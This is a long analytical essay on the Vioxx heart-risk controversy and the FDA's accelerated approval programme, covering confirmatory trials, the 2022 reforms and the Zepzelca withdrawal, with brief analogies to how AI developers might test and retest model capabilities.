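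VIGOR had no placebo group, because patients with rheumatoid arthritis could not reasonably go for months without pain relief. The result could therefore mean that rofecoxib causes heart attacks or that naproxen prevents them, as aspirin does. Merck chose the second explanation, which became known as the naproxen hypothesis. Studies of whether an AI model helps amateurs with a dangerous task have a similar weakness if the comparison group uses a search engine, because the gap between the groups does not show how much either tool helped.

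Naproxen would have had to prevent four in every five heart attacks to explain the whole fivefold difference. Merck's scientists had estimated in 1996 that aspirin prevents 25 to 30%. If naproxen also prevented 30%, rofecoxib would still have multiplied the risk by 3.5 (5 × 0.7). The same adjustment lowers the bottom of the 95% confidence interval from 1.68 to about 1.2, which still indicates harm. The broader count is more favourable to Merck. Its ratio falls from 2.38 to 1.7, and the bottom of its interval falls from 1.39 to just under 1, so chance could only just account for the remaining increase.

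Merck set out its other evidence in *FDA Advisory Committee Background Information* (2005). In a laboratory comparison of several NSAIDs, only naproxen suppressed platelet clumping almost completely from one dose to the next. Flurbiprofen, another NSAID with strong effects on platelets, had cut heart attacks by 71% in a trial of 464 patients who had just been treated for a heart attack. Above all, Merck had two placebo-controlled trials of rofecoxib in people with early Alzheimer's disease or mild memory problems. By September 2000, patients on rofecoxib had had 15% fewer clot-related events than those on placebo.

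This made the naproxen hypothesis reasonable to investigate in 2000, but it did not show that rofecoxib was safe. The patients in the Alzheimer's trials took 25 mg a day, half the VIGOR dose. The confidence interval ran from 47% fewer events to 35% more, so the data did not rule out that the drug raised the risk by a third.

### The heart attacks missing from the published paper

The *New England Journal of Medicine* published VIGOR in November 2000. The paper reported stomach results as the risk on rofecoxib relative to naproxen, but heart attacks as the risk on naproxen relative to rofecoxib, which was 0.2. A reader skimming the paper would have seen good news about naproxen. Berman (2021), in *How Vioxx Exposed Conflicts of Interest at the Food and Drug Administration*, argues that this presentation obscured a nearly fivefold increase in heart attack risk on rofecoxib.

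The paper also left out three heart attacks, all in patients on rofecoxib. The journal's editors recalculated the results with 20 cases instead of 17, and the relative risk rose from 4.25 to 5.00 (Curfman, Morrissey and Drazen, 2005, *Expression of Concern*). The effect was larger among patients with no medical reason to take aspirin, where the count rose from 9 against 4 to 12 against 4. Without the three cases, the danger had seemed concentrated in patients who should have been on aspirin anyway, which would have reassured everyone else.

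A memo dated 5 July 2000, which lawyers obtained by subpoena, showed that at least two of the paper's authors knew about the three heart attacks more than four months before publication. The editors also found that someone had deleted other data on heart problems from the manuscript two days before its first submission. According to CMAJ, Merck replied that the heart attacks happened after a preset cut-off date. The editors answered in 2006 that the cut-off for stomach events was about a month later than the one for heart attacks, and that the paper did not disclose this difference.

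The FDA had data on all 20 heart attacks and made the data public in early 2001, which is how the journal's editors first learned of the missing three. Doctors who relied on the journal knew of only 17, but a relative risk of 4.25 should have alarmed them too.

### The advisory meeting, the warning letter and the new label

Merck gave the VIGOR results to the FDA in June 2000 and asked for a label that reflected rofecoxib's benefit to the stomach. On 8 February 2001, the FDA took the results to its arthritis advisory committee. Shari Targum, an FDA cardiologist, had written beforehand that no placebo-controlled trial of naproxen supported Merck's explanation that naproxen protected the heart. She added that for heart safety, naproxen "would be the preferred drug". That conclusion held whether naproxen was protective or rofecoxib was harmful, since patients had a lower risk of a heart attack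 on naproxen.

Steven Nissen, who later raised safety concerns about rosiglitazone, was on the committee as a consultant. According to Berman, he thought the data suggested that naproxen gave at least some protection, and he warned his colleagues not to overstate the risk of rofecoxib. The committee did want the label to mention the possible danger. Sandra Kweder of the FDA told the Senate Finance Committee that the panel also recommended collecting more information, but Berman finds nothing in the transcript that would have guided the FDA to require a study. No one began a trial designed to measure heart risk. The FDA could not yet order one for a drug like this, although Merck's request for a new label and a new indication gave the agency some leverage.

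Merck meanwhile told doctors that rofecoxib was safe for the heart. The Los Angeles Times article *Vioxx Risks Not Part of Sales Pitch, Files Reveal* describes a "Cardiovascular Card" that the company gave its salespeople in April 2000 to ease doctors' concerns. In May 2001, Merck issued a press release about the drug's "favorable cardiovascular safety profile".

On 17 September 2001, the FDA sent Merck's chief executive an eight-page warning letter. The agency accused the company of a campaign that "minimizes the potentially serious cardiovascular findings" of VIGOR, as quoted in Worst Pills, Best Pills. It called the press release's claim "simply incomprehensible" given the trial's results. It also wrote that "the situation is not at all clear" on the naproxen hypothesis, according to California Healthline's *FDA Warns Merck about ‘Misleading’ Arthritis Drug Ads*. The FDA told Merck to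 stop the promotions and send doctors a correction.

The label changed on 11 April 2002, 22 months after the FDA received the results. The new text described the heart attacks in VIGOR and advised against long-term use of the 50 mg dose. It also included the reassuring data from the Alzheimer's trials and placed the heart risk under "Precautions" instead of the more prominent "Warnings". At the same time, the FDA approved rofecoxib for rheumatoid arthritis, a use that Merck had already promoted for nearly three years, according to the Justice Department. David Graham, a drug-safety scientist at the FDA, testified that the new label had no effect on how often doctors prescribed the high dose. In 2007, Congress set deadlines for label changes with delays like this one in mind.

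### APPROVe and the end of sales

APPROVe, a trial of rofecoxib against placebo, was under way throughout the argument about VIGOR. It tested whether the drug could prevent bowel polyps, some of which turn into cancer. It had started enrolling patients in February 2000, before the VIGOR results were known. Because its patients did not need painkillers, half of them could take a placebo for three years.

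*Cardiovascular Events Associated with Rofecoxib in a Colorectal Adenoma Chemoprevention Trial* (Bresalier, Sandler and colleagues, 2005) reports on 2,586 patients. An outside committee judged each suspected clot-related event without knowing which pill the patient had taken.

| | Rofecoxib, 25 mg a day | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 1,287 | 1,299 |
| Patient-years of follow-up | 3,059 | 3,327 |
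| Patients with a confirmed event | 46 | 26 |
| Events per 100 patient-years | 1.50 | 0.78 |
| Heart attacks | 21 | 9 |
| Deaths from any cause | 10 | 10 |

The difference is 0.72 events per 100 patient-years, or about one extra event for every 140 people who take the drug for a year. The relative risk was 1.92, with a confidence interval from 1.19 to 3.11, so the trial showed that the drug raised the risk but not precisely by how much. Nobody in the comparison group was on naproxen, so the naproxen hypothesis could not explain the result, and the patients had taken an ordinary dose of rofecoxib. Naproxen may still have prevented some heart attacks in VIGOR while rofecoxib caused others.

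The safety board recommended stopping the trial about two months early. Merck asked the FDA for a meeting on 27 September 2004, presented the data the next day and announced on 30 September that it was taking rofecoxib off the market worldwide. The FDA did not order this. It said that Merck had decided "independent of input from FDA" and that the agency had not yet reviewed the data in the same depth. A drug's approval does not legally end when the company stops selling it, and the FDA had not begun the process of ending rofecoxib's approval.

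Peter Kim, Merck's head of research, stressed that the extra risk had appeared only "after 18 months", according to KFF Health News' *Merck Withdraws Arthritis Drug Vioxx From Market Over Safety Concerns*. If true, this would have meant that short-term use of rofecoxib carried no extra risk, and it would have helped Merck defend itself against lawsuits from patients who had taken the drug for a few weeks. Bresalier and colleagues supported the claim with a test of whether the relative risk had changed during the trial (p = 0.01).

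The journal corrected this in June 2006. The paper's methods section described a test based on the logarithm of time, but the published p-value came from a test based on time itself. The described test gave a p-value of 0.07, and the researchers dropped the claim. *Cardiovascular events associated with rofecoxib* (2008), which included follow-up after treatment ended, reported 59 heart attacks, strokes and related deaths in the rofecoxib group and 34 in the placebo group, with no substantial change in the relative risk over time. APPROVe was too small to show when the danger began, but in VIGOR, according to Merck, the two groups had started to diverge after about a month.

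### How early the harm was knowable

Critics argue that Merck and the FDA had enough evidence to act years before APPROVe ended. Mukherjee, Nissen and Topol made the first prominent case for this in *JAMA* in August 2001. *The sad story of Vioxx, and what we should learn from it* (Karha and Topol, 2004) recounts how the *JAMA* paper compared VIGOR with earlier trials of ways to prevent a first heart attack. Patients on rofecoxib had heart attacks at a rate of 0.74% a year, against 0.52% in the placebo groups of those trials.

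This comparison was suggestive at best. Rheumatoid arthritis itself raises the risk of heart disease, which could explain a gap of that size. The figures also give some support to Merck. At 0.52% a year, each group in VIGOR would have had about 14 heart attacks. There were 20 on rofecoxib and 4 on naproxen, which would fit some harm from rofecoxib and either some protection from naproxen or luck in that group. The *JAMA* paper did not claim to have proved harm, and it rightly called for a trial designed to measure it.

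*Risk of cardiovascular events and rofecoxib* (Jüni and colleagues, 2004) pooled trials in patients with arthritis and similar conditions to show how the evidence had accumulated over time. By the end of 2000, those trials had recorded 52 heart attacks among 20,742 patients, and the risk of heart attack was 2.3 times as high on rofecoxib as in the comparison groups, with a confidence interval from 1.2 to 4.3. The size of the increase did not clearly depend on whether the comparison drug was naproxen. The paper concluded that rofecoxib should have been withdrawn several years earlier. But a large share of those heart attacks came from VIGOR, and the analysis left out the Alzheimer's trials, which were Merck's best evidence.

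Ross and colleagues (2009), in *Pooled Analysis of Rofecoxib Placebo-Controlled Clinical Trial Data*, dealt with both problems by using only trials with a placebo group, including the Alzheimer's trials, and counting deaths from any cause together with clot-related events. With the data available in December 2000, the risk was about twice as high on rofecoxib, but chance could explain the difference. By June 2001, the estimated increase in risk was 35%, at the edge of statistical significance. By April 2002, the month of the new label, it was 39%, with a confidence interval from 7% to 80%. Several team members had consulted for people suing Merck, which gave them access to company data that other researchers did not have.

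Merck had also pooled its trials, but reached the opposite conclusion. Its last update, which used data up to June 2003 from more than 32,000 patients, found no difference between rofecoxib and placebo. One likely reason is that Merck counted only heart attacks, strokes and deaths from vascular or unknown causes, whereas Ross and colleagues included every death. In the Alzheimer's trials, 36 patients died while taking rofecoxib and 19 while taking placebo, but Merck saw no pattern in the causes of death that would implicate the drug.

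The most defensible date is probably between mid-2001 and April 2002, and only for someone with all of Merck's data, which outsiders did not have. But a dedicated trial did not require proof of harm, and VIGOR had given ample reason for one by the spring of 2000. Merck considered such a trial. According to a slide for its executives, quoted in the testimony to the Senate Finance Committee, there was "no compelling marketing need" for it. The company decided instead to combine heart data from APPROVe and two cancer trials, with more than 25,000 people in all. It finished the plan in October 2002, but the board meant to oversee the combined data never met.

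Kweder defended the FDA's record before the senators. She argued that studies of insurance and medical records had given conflicting results and could not fully adjust for differences between patients. APPROVe was the first trial to show a difference from placebo. She also credited the discovery to the FDA's "vigilance in requiring these long-term outcome trials". The agency had insisted on careful monitoring of heart problems, but Merck had designed APPROVe to study polyps and had begun enrolling patients months before the FDA saw the VIGOR results.

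Graham blamed the agency's standard of proof. He argued that the FDA treated an approved drug as safe until someone showed with 95% certainty that it was not, and that the studies needed to show this were often too large to run. His account of the statistics was loose, since a significance test does not give the probability that a drug is harmful. But he was right that the standard favours whatever the FDA has already decided. It protects patients from useless drugs before approval, but makes it harder to act on evidence of harm once a drug is on the market.

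### How many people rofecoxib harmed

Graham told the senators that rofecoxib had caused between 88,000 and 139,000 extra heart attacks and sudden cardiac deaths in the United States. When he and his colleagues published the estimate in *The Lancet* in 2005, they gave the upper figure as 140,000 and described the cases as "serious coronary heart disease". Graham estimated the total by applying the increases in risk from VIGOR and APPROVe to the number of Americans who had used the drug, rather than counting individual cases.

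A rough version of the calculation starts with the 100 million or so rofecoxib prescriptions that pharmacies dispensed in the United States. If each lasted a month, they add up to 8.3 million patient-years. Psaty cited a rate of 1.16 heart attacks per 100 patient-years among ordinary users of naproxen. At that rate, about 97,000 heart attacks would have occurred without any effect from rofecoxib. If rofecoxib multiplied the risk by 1.92, as in APPROVe, it would have added another 89,000.

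The result depends heavily on the relative risk. The lower end of the APPROVe interval, 1.19, gives 18,000 extra heart attacks, and the upper end, 3.11, gives 204,000. The result also depends on what rofecoxib is compared with. Graham had also worked on a study of 1.4 million members of Kaiser Permanente, a Californian health plan. Compared with patients on celecoxib, a rival COX-2 drug sold as Celebrex, patients on ordinary doses of rofecoxib had 1.5 times the risk and patients on high doses had 3.7 times. That study led to an estimate of about 28,000 cases. Graham called it extremely conservative, but it may be closer to what would have happened if patients had switched to another painkiller.

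Tens of thousands of cases is therefore a reasonable estimate, but the range of 88,000 to 140,000 is much too narrow. The number of deaths is even less certain. Graham assumed that 30 to 40% of the cases were fatal, which gives roughly 26,000 to 56,000 deaths, but the two groups in APPROVe had the same number of deaths.

### The 2005 votes and the wider class

In February 2005, the FDA asked 32 advisers whether rofecoxib and its two American rivals, celecoxib and valdecoxib (sold as Bextra), belonged on the market. *Cardiovascular risk associated with celecoxib in a clinical trial* (2005) reported new evidence against celecoxib from another polyp-prevention trial, which had 2,035 patients. Serious heart problems and strokes affected 1.0% of patients on placebo, 2.3% on the lower dose and 3.4% on the higher one.

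The advisers agreed unanimously that all three drugs raised the risk of heart problems. They still voted 31 to 1 to keep celecoxib on the market, 17 to 13 with two abstentions to keep valdecoxib, and 17 to 15 to allow rofecoxib to return. *The New York Times* then reported that ten of the 32 advisers had ties to the drugs' makers and that nine of those ten had voted for rofecoxib. Without those ten, the vote would have been 14 to 8 against it.

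The FDA did not follow all of this advice. In April 2005, it asked Pfizer to stop selling valdecoxib, which also caused rare but sometimes fatal skin reactions, according to CBS News' *Timeline Of Vioxx-Related Events*. Celecoxib stayed on sale. Merck never brought rofecoxib back. It could apply to do so, but Pink Sheet's *Vioxx Re-Approval Standards Outlined In FDA Memo* reported that the company would first have to address the heart risk and face another advisory committee.

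The FDA also concluded that the available trials did not show COX-2 drugs to be clearly worse for the heart than older NSAIDs, and it required a boxed warning about heart attacks and strokes on prescription NSAIDs generally, including naproxen. In 2015, the agency strengthened the warning to state that the risk can begin within the first weeks of use.

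## Accelerated approval and the trials that must confirm it

The FDA could not order Merck to study rofecoxib's heart risk, but since 1992 it has required a confirmatory trial after one kind of approval, called accelerated approval. A sponsor may start selling a drug for a serious disease on evidence that the drug probably helps, and must then run the trial to find out whether it does. An AI developer would accept similar terms if it released a model on a tentative finding that the model was below a threshold and committed to testing it again.

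### How the bargain works

To qualify for accelerated approval, a drug must treat a serious or life-threatening disease, and the FDA also considers how rare the disease is and whether patients have other treatments. The sponsor must show that the drug affects a surrogate endpoint, such as tumour size, that is "reasonably likely to predict clinical benefit". FDA's *Accelerated Approval and Considerations for Determining Whether a Confirmatory Trial is Underway* (2025) quotes this wording from the law. The law also accepts an intermediate endpoint, a benefit to patients that appears earlier than the effect on death or irreversible harm.

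If the FDA agrees, the drug goes on sale while the sponsor runs the confirmatory trial, which usually assigns patients at random to the new drug or another treatment. If the trial succeeds, the FDA converts the accelerated approval into an ordinary one. If the trial fails, the FDA normally asks the sponsor to give up the indication, and most sponsors do.

*Strengthening the FDA's Accelerated Approval Pathway* (Kaltenboeck, Ollendorf and Emond, 2026) distinguishes surrogates from clinical endpoints, which measure how patients feel, function or survive. The FDA trusts some surrogates enough to grant ordinary approvals on them, such as lower LDL cholesterol as evidence that a drug will prevent heart disease. Accelerated approval allows surrogates with a weaker record, but a surrogate must do more than rise and fall with the disease, because a drug might change the surrogate without changing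 the outcome. For example, a pill that lowers a patient's temperature does not cure pneumonia, even though fever tracks the severity of many infections.

Trials for accelerated approval are usually smaller or shorter than trials for ordinary approval, so the FDA also knows less about rare and delayed harms. The agency considers a late confirmatory trial especially serious when the drug is toxic, because more patients suffer side effects without knowing whether the drug helps them.

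### Origins in the HIV epidemic

In the 1980s, trials of AIDS drugs had to count deaths, which could take years, and patients were dying in the meantime. A blood test could show within months whether a drug raised the number of CD4 cells, the immune cells that HIV destroys. Patients and activists pressed the FDA to act on that kind of evidence. According to the FDA Law Blog, the agency issued a rule for accelerated approval in 1992, and Congress wrote the programme into law in 1997 and revised it in 2012.

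The programme gave patients early access to HIV drugs and later to imatinib (Gleevec), which greatly improved the treatment of one form of leukaemia. The FDA granted 278 accelerated approvals between 1992 and 2021. Cancer gradually replaced HIV as the programme's main use. According to *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs* (Naci, Shahzad and colleagues, 2025), cancer drugs made up more than 80% of accelerated approvals from 2010 to 2020.

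### How a drug can shrink tumours without lengthening life

Cancer researchers mostly use two surrogates. The response rate is the share of patients whose tumours shrink by a set amount. Progression-free survival is the time until a patient's cancer grows or the patient dies. Tumours seldom shrink without treatment, so a sponsor can measure the response rate in a single group of patients who all take the drug. To show that patients live longer, the sponsor needs a second group for comparison and has to wait for deaths.

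Suppose 100 patients with an advanced cancer would live for 12 months on average without a new drug. The drug shrinks the tumours of 30 patients, who each live two months longer as a result, a total gain of 60 months. But it damages the bone marrow, and six patients die of infections ten months early, a total loss of 60 months. Researchers who measure tumours will report a response rate of 30%, while those who measure survival will find no difference on average.

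Kaltenboeck and colleagues attribute Avastin's failure in breast cancer partly to this kind of offset, because more patients died from the treatment. Progression-free survival can even improve while patients die sooner. They say this happens most often when the effect on the tumour is small or the drug is very toxic, and they trace much of the toxicity to cancer researchers' old habit of giving the highest dose patients can tolerate. Tumours can also shrink briefly and then grow back faster, which a response rate does not show.

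The survival trial can also understate a drug's benefit, because in many trials doctors let patients in the comparison group switch to the new drug once their cancer grows. If the drug adds four months of survival no matter when patients start it, and half of the comparison group switches, that group gains two months on average. The trial will then show a benefit of two months instead of four, and may be too small to detect it. A failed confirmatory trial is therefore strong evidence against a drug only if the trial was designed well enough to detect a real benefit.

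Regulators also have to decide how large a change in the surrogate is enough. Boys with Duchenne muscular dystrophy cannot make dystrophin, a protein that protects muscle. People with a milder form of the disease typically have 10 to 50% of the normal amount, and key FDA staff thought a drug would have to raise dystrophin to at least 10% of normal to be reasonably likely to help. In 2016, the FDA gave accelerated approval to eteplirsen (Exondys 51), which had raised it to less than 1%. The sponsor, Sarepta, has since missed the deadline for confirming the drug's benefit and still sells it. In November 2025, Sarepta published confirmatory results for two related drugs. After 96 weeks, the difference in stair climbing between boys who took the drugs and boys on placebo was not statistically significant. Dystrophin may well have been a reasonable surrogate for a drug that raised it much more.

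### What Congress changed in 2022

In June 2021, the FDA gave accelerated approval to aducanumab (Aduhelm) for Alzheimer's disease because it removed amyloid plaque, a protein deposit, from patients' brains. The agency's advisers had voted against ordinary approval based on the evidence about patients' symptoms, and three of them resigned after the FDA approved the drug. In 2022, the health department's inspector general reported that 104 drugs with accelerated approval had unfinished confirmatory trials, and that trials for 35 of those drugs were behind their original schedule.

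Congress responded in December 2022 with the Food and Drug Omnibus Reform Act (FDORA). It lets the FDA require a confirmatory trial to be under way before approval, or to start within a set time afterwards. By the day of approval, the FDA must set conditions for the trial, which can include enrolment targets and a completion date. The sponsor must report its progress about every 180 days instead of once a year, and the FDA must publish these reports. A sponsor that fails to run the trial diligently can lose the approval through a faster withdrawal procedure.

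The requirement to start early addresses the difficulty of recruiting patients after approval. Before approval, patients may have to join a trial to get a new drug. Afterwards, their doctors can prescribe it, and few patients will accept a one-in-two chance of placebo. Kaltenboeck and colleagues interviewed companies and insurers, and the companies largely welcomed the requirement because it helps them recruit. This reason doesn't apply to AI, since releasing a model usually makes it easier to test by letting more outsiders use it. A developer would still have a reason to begin a repeat test before release, because it has less to gain from a quick answer once the model is earning money.

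In two draft guidance documents, the FDA explained how it would use the law. *Accelerated approval* (Al-Faruque, 2024) summarised the first, from December 2024. Under that draft, the FDA would not consider accelerated approval if the sponsor could not feasibly complete an adequate trial of the drug's benefit. The label would have to describe the uncertainty about that benefit in the section on the drug's uses, where doctors are most likely to see it.

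The second draft, from January 2025, defines "underway" by three tests:

- The trial has a completion date that fits its design and aims.
- The sponsor's progress and plans make it reasonable to expect completion on time.
- The trial has started to enrol patients.

The FDA will not count patients in a preliminary phase that only looks for the right dose. If it expects recruitment to be especially hard after approval, it may require enrolment to be complete before approval. The draft also describes a simpler option, in which the sponsor runs a single randomised trial. An early analysis of the surrogate endpoint supports the accelerated approval, and the same patients stay in the trial until there is enough evidence to tell whether they benefit.

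The FDA began enforcing the idea before it wrote down how it would judge whether a trial was underway. It rejected the cancer drug odronextamab in March 2024 over enrolment in its confirmatory trials, and an executive at its sponsor, Regeneron, complained that nobody knew what "well underway" meant, according to BioSpace's *When Are Confirmatory Trials 'Underway'?*. But the drafts allow exceptions for very rare diseases, and the FDA has used them. In September 2025, it approved elamipretide (Forzinity) for Barth syndrome, which affects fewer than 150 Americans, and gave the company until early 2026 to begin enrolling patients in the confirmatory trial. The company had hoped to fund the trial by selling a voucher for faster FDA review, which it would receive upon approval.

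The FDA's drafts of December 2024 and January 2025 were still not final in May 2026. Clinical Leader (2026) reported this for the December draft, and the FDA still marked the January draft "Not for implementation". The FDA's June 2026 draft guidance on substantial evidence may matter more in the long run. In it, the agency prefers clinical endpoints "when feasible" and calls surrogates an alternative. Arnold & Porter read this as a possible sign of a broader shift in the FDA's thinking on accelerated approval.

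Critics think Congress should have demanded better evidence when it reformed accelerated approval. Reshma Ramachandran, a physician and researcher at Yale, called FDORA "a mixed bag" in AHCJ's *Why journalists should scrutinize the FDA’s accelerated drug approval process*. She expected it to shorten the time patients spend in uncertainty, but not to reduce the uncertainty at the start. Congress had declined to require better evidence for surrogates, or confirmatory trials that measure outcomes patients care about. Opponents of stricter standards replied that people with fatal diseases benefit from looser ones.

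### How many approvals the trials have confirmed

Three studies have tracked what happened to cancer drugs after accelerated approval. *Predictors of withdrawal of anticancer drug indications granted accelerated approval* covers 1992 to 2022, and a study by Naci and colleagues covers 2012 to 2020. *Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval* (Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff, 2024) follows approvals from 2013 to 2017 for more than five years. All three count indications, so a drug that treats two cancers can appear twice.

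| Years of approval | Cancer indications | Converted to ordinary approval | Withdrawn | Unresolved | Status as of |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1992–2022 | 167 | 102 (61%) | 31 (19%) | 34 (20%) | August 2024 |
| 2012–2020 | 90 | 51 (57%) | 16 (18%) | 23 (26%) | November 2024 |
| 2013–2017 | 46 | 29 (63%) | 10 (22%) | 7 (15%) | A median of 6.3 years after approval |

In the longest series, the median time was 3.1 years to conversion to regular approval and 3.8 years to withdrawal. Drugs for diseases other than cancer appear to do somewhat better. *US Food and Drug Administration Accelerated Approval Program for Nononcology Drug Indications* found that the FDA had converted three-quarters of 57 indications approved between 1992 and 2018, and that the programme had brought them to patients about 4.5 years sooner. One in five of the confirmatory trials for these indications failed to meet the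 FDA's requirements, but the agency withdrew only one indication for lack of efficacy, more than 11 years after approving it.

Conversion does not mean that patients live longer or feel better, so the conversion rate among resolved cases, about three in four, overstates how often the surrogates are right. Liu and colleagues checked for either benefit and found it in only 20 of the 46 indications (43%). Another 19 showed neither, and seven had no results yet, so the surrogate was right in about half of the indications with results. The FDA converted 29 of the 46, so at least nine conversions went to drugs that had not shown either benefit.

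The FDA can convert so many accelerated approvals to regular approval because it often accepts a second surrogate as confirmation of the first. Liu and colleagues studied 48 conversions of approvals from 2013 to 2023. Nineteen relied on longer survival, 21 on progression-free survival and seven on response rates, and the FDA granted one despite a negative trial. *Spending by the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services* examined 38 drugs that received accelerated approval between 2012 and 2017. For 23 of them, every required trial used a surrogate as its main measure, so the trials could succeed and still leave doctors unsure whether patients benefited.

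Longer progression-free survival can matter to patients, because a growing tumour can cause pain and force a change of treatment. But a delay that matters should usually improve quality of life, which Liu and colleagues counted as a benefit. Their figure could still be too low, because larger or longer trials might find effects of some drugs that the first trials missed, or too high, because a statistically significant gain may be too small for patients to notice.

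Edward Cliff, the study's senior author, said in AACR's *Fewer Than Half of Accelerated Approval Drugs Showed Clinical Benefit* (2024) that the FDA "relinquishes significant leverage" when it converts an accelerated approval to a regular one, because it then has less power to get further trials finished or to withdraw the drug.

The FDA has become more willing to withdraw cancer indications. Its list of withdrawn cancer indications, *Withdrawn*, had 31 entries in May 2026, 23 of them dated 2021 or later. The time from approval to withdrawal varies widely. The FDA removed both indications of the lymphoma drug umbralisib (Ukoniq) within 16 months of approving them. Celecoxib, the rival of rofecoxib, held an accelerated approval for more than 12 years for reducing bowel polyps in people with an inherited disease.

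It is less clear that the whole process has sped up. Kaltenboeck and colleagues cite an analysis in which the average time to conversion fell from 4.3 years for 1992–2013 to 2.3 years for 2014–2024, while the time to withdrawal fell from 9.5 to 3.2 years. These figures may exaggerate the improvement, because a drug approved in 2022 can enter the recent average only if the FDA has already ruled on it, which leaves out the slow cases. Liu and colleagues, who studied a shorter period, also found faster withdrawals, but the time to conversion rose from 1.6 to 3.6 years.

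Pralatrexate (Folotyn), which the FDA approved for a rare lymphoma in September 2009, was still on the agency's *Ongoing* list in July 2026, almost 17 years later. Newer approvals can also have long deadlines. The sponsor of dordaviprone (Modeyso), which the FDA approved for a rare brain tumour in August 2025, has until July 2031 to complete the required trials. So it will take years to learn whether FDORA has made much difference.

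Drugs whose accelerated approval remains unresolved are probably worse than average. *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* looked at 102 cancer indications that the FDA converted to full approval. Those with safety concerns or a low clinical benefit at accelerated approval took longer to convert, and those with a high benefit in the confirmatory trial converted sooner. Doctors should therefore treat a long delay as mild evidence against a drug, though a rare disease or slow recruitment can also explain it.

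### Zepzelca

Lurbinectedin, sold as Zepzelca, lost one of its approvals in September 2026. The FDA had given it accelerated approval in June 2020 for small cell lung cancer that had grown during or after platinum-based chemotherapy. These patients usually die within a year. The FDA based that approval on how often tumours shrank and how long they stayed smaller in a trial of 105 patients with no comparison group.

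The sponsor, Jazz Pharmaceuticals, had to submit a confirmatory trial by 28 February 2021. The FDA had suggested using ATLANTIS, which was already under way. ATLANTIS failed about six months after the approval because patients on Zepzelca and doxorubicin, another chemotherapy drug, lived no longer than patients on standard chemotherapy. In 2022, the FDA rejected a petition to withdraw Zepzelca. According to Fierce Pharma's *Jazz to withdraw Zepzelca with FDA in second-line small cell lung cancer*, the agency noted that ATLANTIS had used a lower dose than the approved one and that patients had few alternatives. Pink Sheet's *Failed Confirmatory Trial Won’t Force Withdrawal Of Zepzelca’s Accelerated Approval* adds that Jazz had two more trials in progress, with different designs.

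The objection to the dose was fair, since ATLANTIS did not test the drug as doctors were using it. But the FDA had named this trial as possible confirmation. If a failure at the lower dose would prove little, the agency could have asked for a better trial in 2020 and had an answer sooner. An AI developer that plans to repeat a capability test should likewise decide in advance what result would overturn its first finding.

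In the next trial, LAGOON, one group of patients received Zepzelca alone at the approved dose, a second received a lower dose with the chemotherapy drug irinotecan, and a third received standard chemotherapy. Jazz Pharmaceuticals (2026) announced the results on 12 June.

| | Zepzelca alone | Zepzelca plus irinotecan | Standard chemotherapy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 240 | 242 | 242 |
| Median survival | 8.7 months | 10.9 months | 10.7 months |
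| Rate of death compared with chemotherapy | 19% higher | 10% lower | – |
| 95% confidence interval | 4% lower to 48% higher | 27% lower to 12% higher | – |
| Severe treatment-related side effects | 35% | 62.6% | 64.4% |

LAGOON made a worthwhile gain in survival from Zepzelca very unlikely, but it did not prove that the drug shortens life, because the confidence interval for the drug alone includes the possibility of no difference. Jazz noted that the trial, unlike the one behind the 2020 approval, had admitted patients whose cancer had spread to the brain or spinal cord. Those patients had a median survival of 7.1 months on Zepzelca, against 10.3 on chemotherapy. The other patients also lived no longer on Zepzelca, with a median of 9.6 months against 10.7. Jazz also said that the chemotherapy group had lived longer than such patients usually did in the past, which shows why a trial without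 a comparison group can mislead.

In August, Jazz said it would ask the FDA to remove the indication, and the agency withdrew it on 30 September 2026, according to *FDA Withdraws Zepzelca Approval for Previously Treated Small Cell Lung Cancer* (Attobrah, 2026). Getting a usable result had taken six years, and the formal removal came less than four months after the results were announced.

Zepzelca itself stayed on the market. In October 2025, the FDA had approved it together with the immune therapy atezolizumab for patients whose lung cancer had not grown during their first treatment. The approval was based on IMforte, a randomised trial of 483 patients. Median survival was 13.2 months on the combination and 10.6 months on atezolizumab alone. The FDA (2025) estimated that the combination reduced the rate of death by 27%, with a confidence interval from 5% to 43%. A drug can help at one stage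 of a disease and fail at another, so it makes sense to withdraw indications one at a time. But doctors may still prescribe Zepzelca for the withdrawn use, because pharmacies continue to stock it.

The programme has also worked well in small cell lung cancer. In May 2024 the FDA gave accelerated approval to tarlatamab (Imdelltra) for much the same patients as Zepzelca, and FDA's *Verified Clinical Benefit* lists its conversion to regular approval in November 2025, only 18 months later. This weakened the argument that patients needed Zepzelca because they had few alternatives.

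### Earlier access and the years without proof

Supporters of accelerated approval argue that patients also die when drugs are delayed. Pembrolizumab (Keytruda) received accelerated approval for advanced melanoma in 2014, which Merck says made it available about three years earlier than an ordinary approval would have. Many people with melanoma at the time could not have waited that long, and patients on Keytruda have since proved much more likely to survive for ten years than patients on older treatments.

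Naci and colleagues estimated that 178,708 Medicare patients used cancer drugs between accelerated approval and the FDA's final decision, or the end of 2020 if no decision had come. By the end of 2022, these patients had gained an estimated 76,164 years of life compared with patients on older treatments. That averages about five months per patient, but very few patients gained that amount. Three indications, one for melanoma and two for lung cancer, produced 68% of the gain. Of the 90 indications studied, 41 produced no gain, 35 produced up to half a year per patient, ten produced more than that, and four shortened lives.

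An industry-sponsored study estimated a much larger total, 263,000 years across 911,000 patients. Naci and colleagues criticised it for leaving out 47% of eligible indications and for relying partly on non-randomised trials. But the two estimates are closer than their totals imply, because the industry study covers patients of all ages and its average gain per patient is only three and a half months, less than the Medicare average. Both estimates suggest a substantial benefit.

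The Medicare estimate may overstate the drugs' benefits in some ways and understate them in others. It counted survival gains that could have been due to chance and did not separately account for nonfatal side effects. For drugs with no survival data, it assumed no gain, which probably missed some real ones. It also ignored improvements in quality of life, although these are rare among cancer drugs.

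About 45% of the Medicare patients took a drug for an indication in which it prolonged life, while 48% took one for an indication without a survival benefit. By 2020, patients starting a drug without a survival benefit outnumbered those starting one with a benefit by almost two to one. Part of the reason may be that the FDA takes longer to reach a decision on drugs that don't prolong life, which gives patients more time to start them. Among breast cancer indications, the FDA took an average of 36 months to reach a decision on these drugs, compared with 16 months for drugs that did prolong life.

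Patients also differ in how much evidence they want. Naci and colleagues note that some people with advanced cancer will accept an unproven drug because they do not have time to wait, while many others want more certainty that a drug will help them live longer, and some would wait for it. A stricter approval standard would protect the second group but delay drugs for the first. Faster confirmatory trials would help both, because effective drugs would stay on sale and ineffective ones would be withdrawn sooner.

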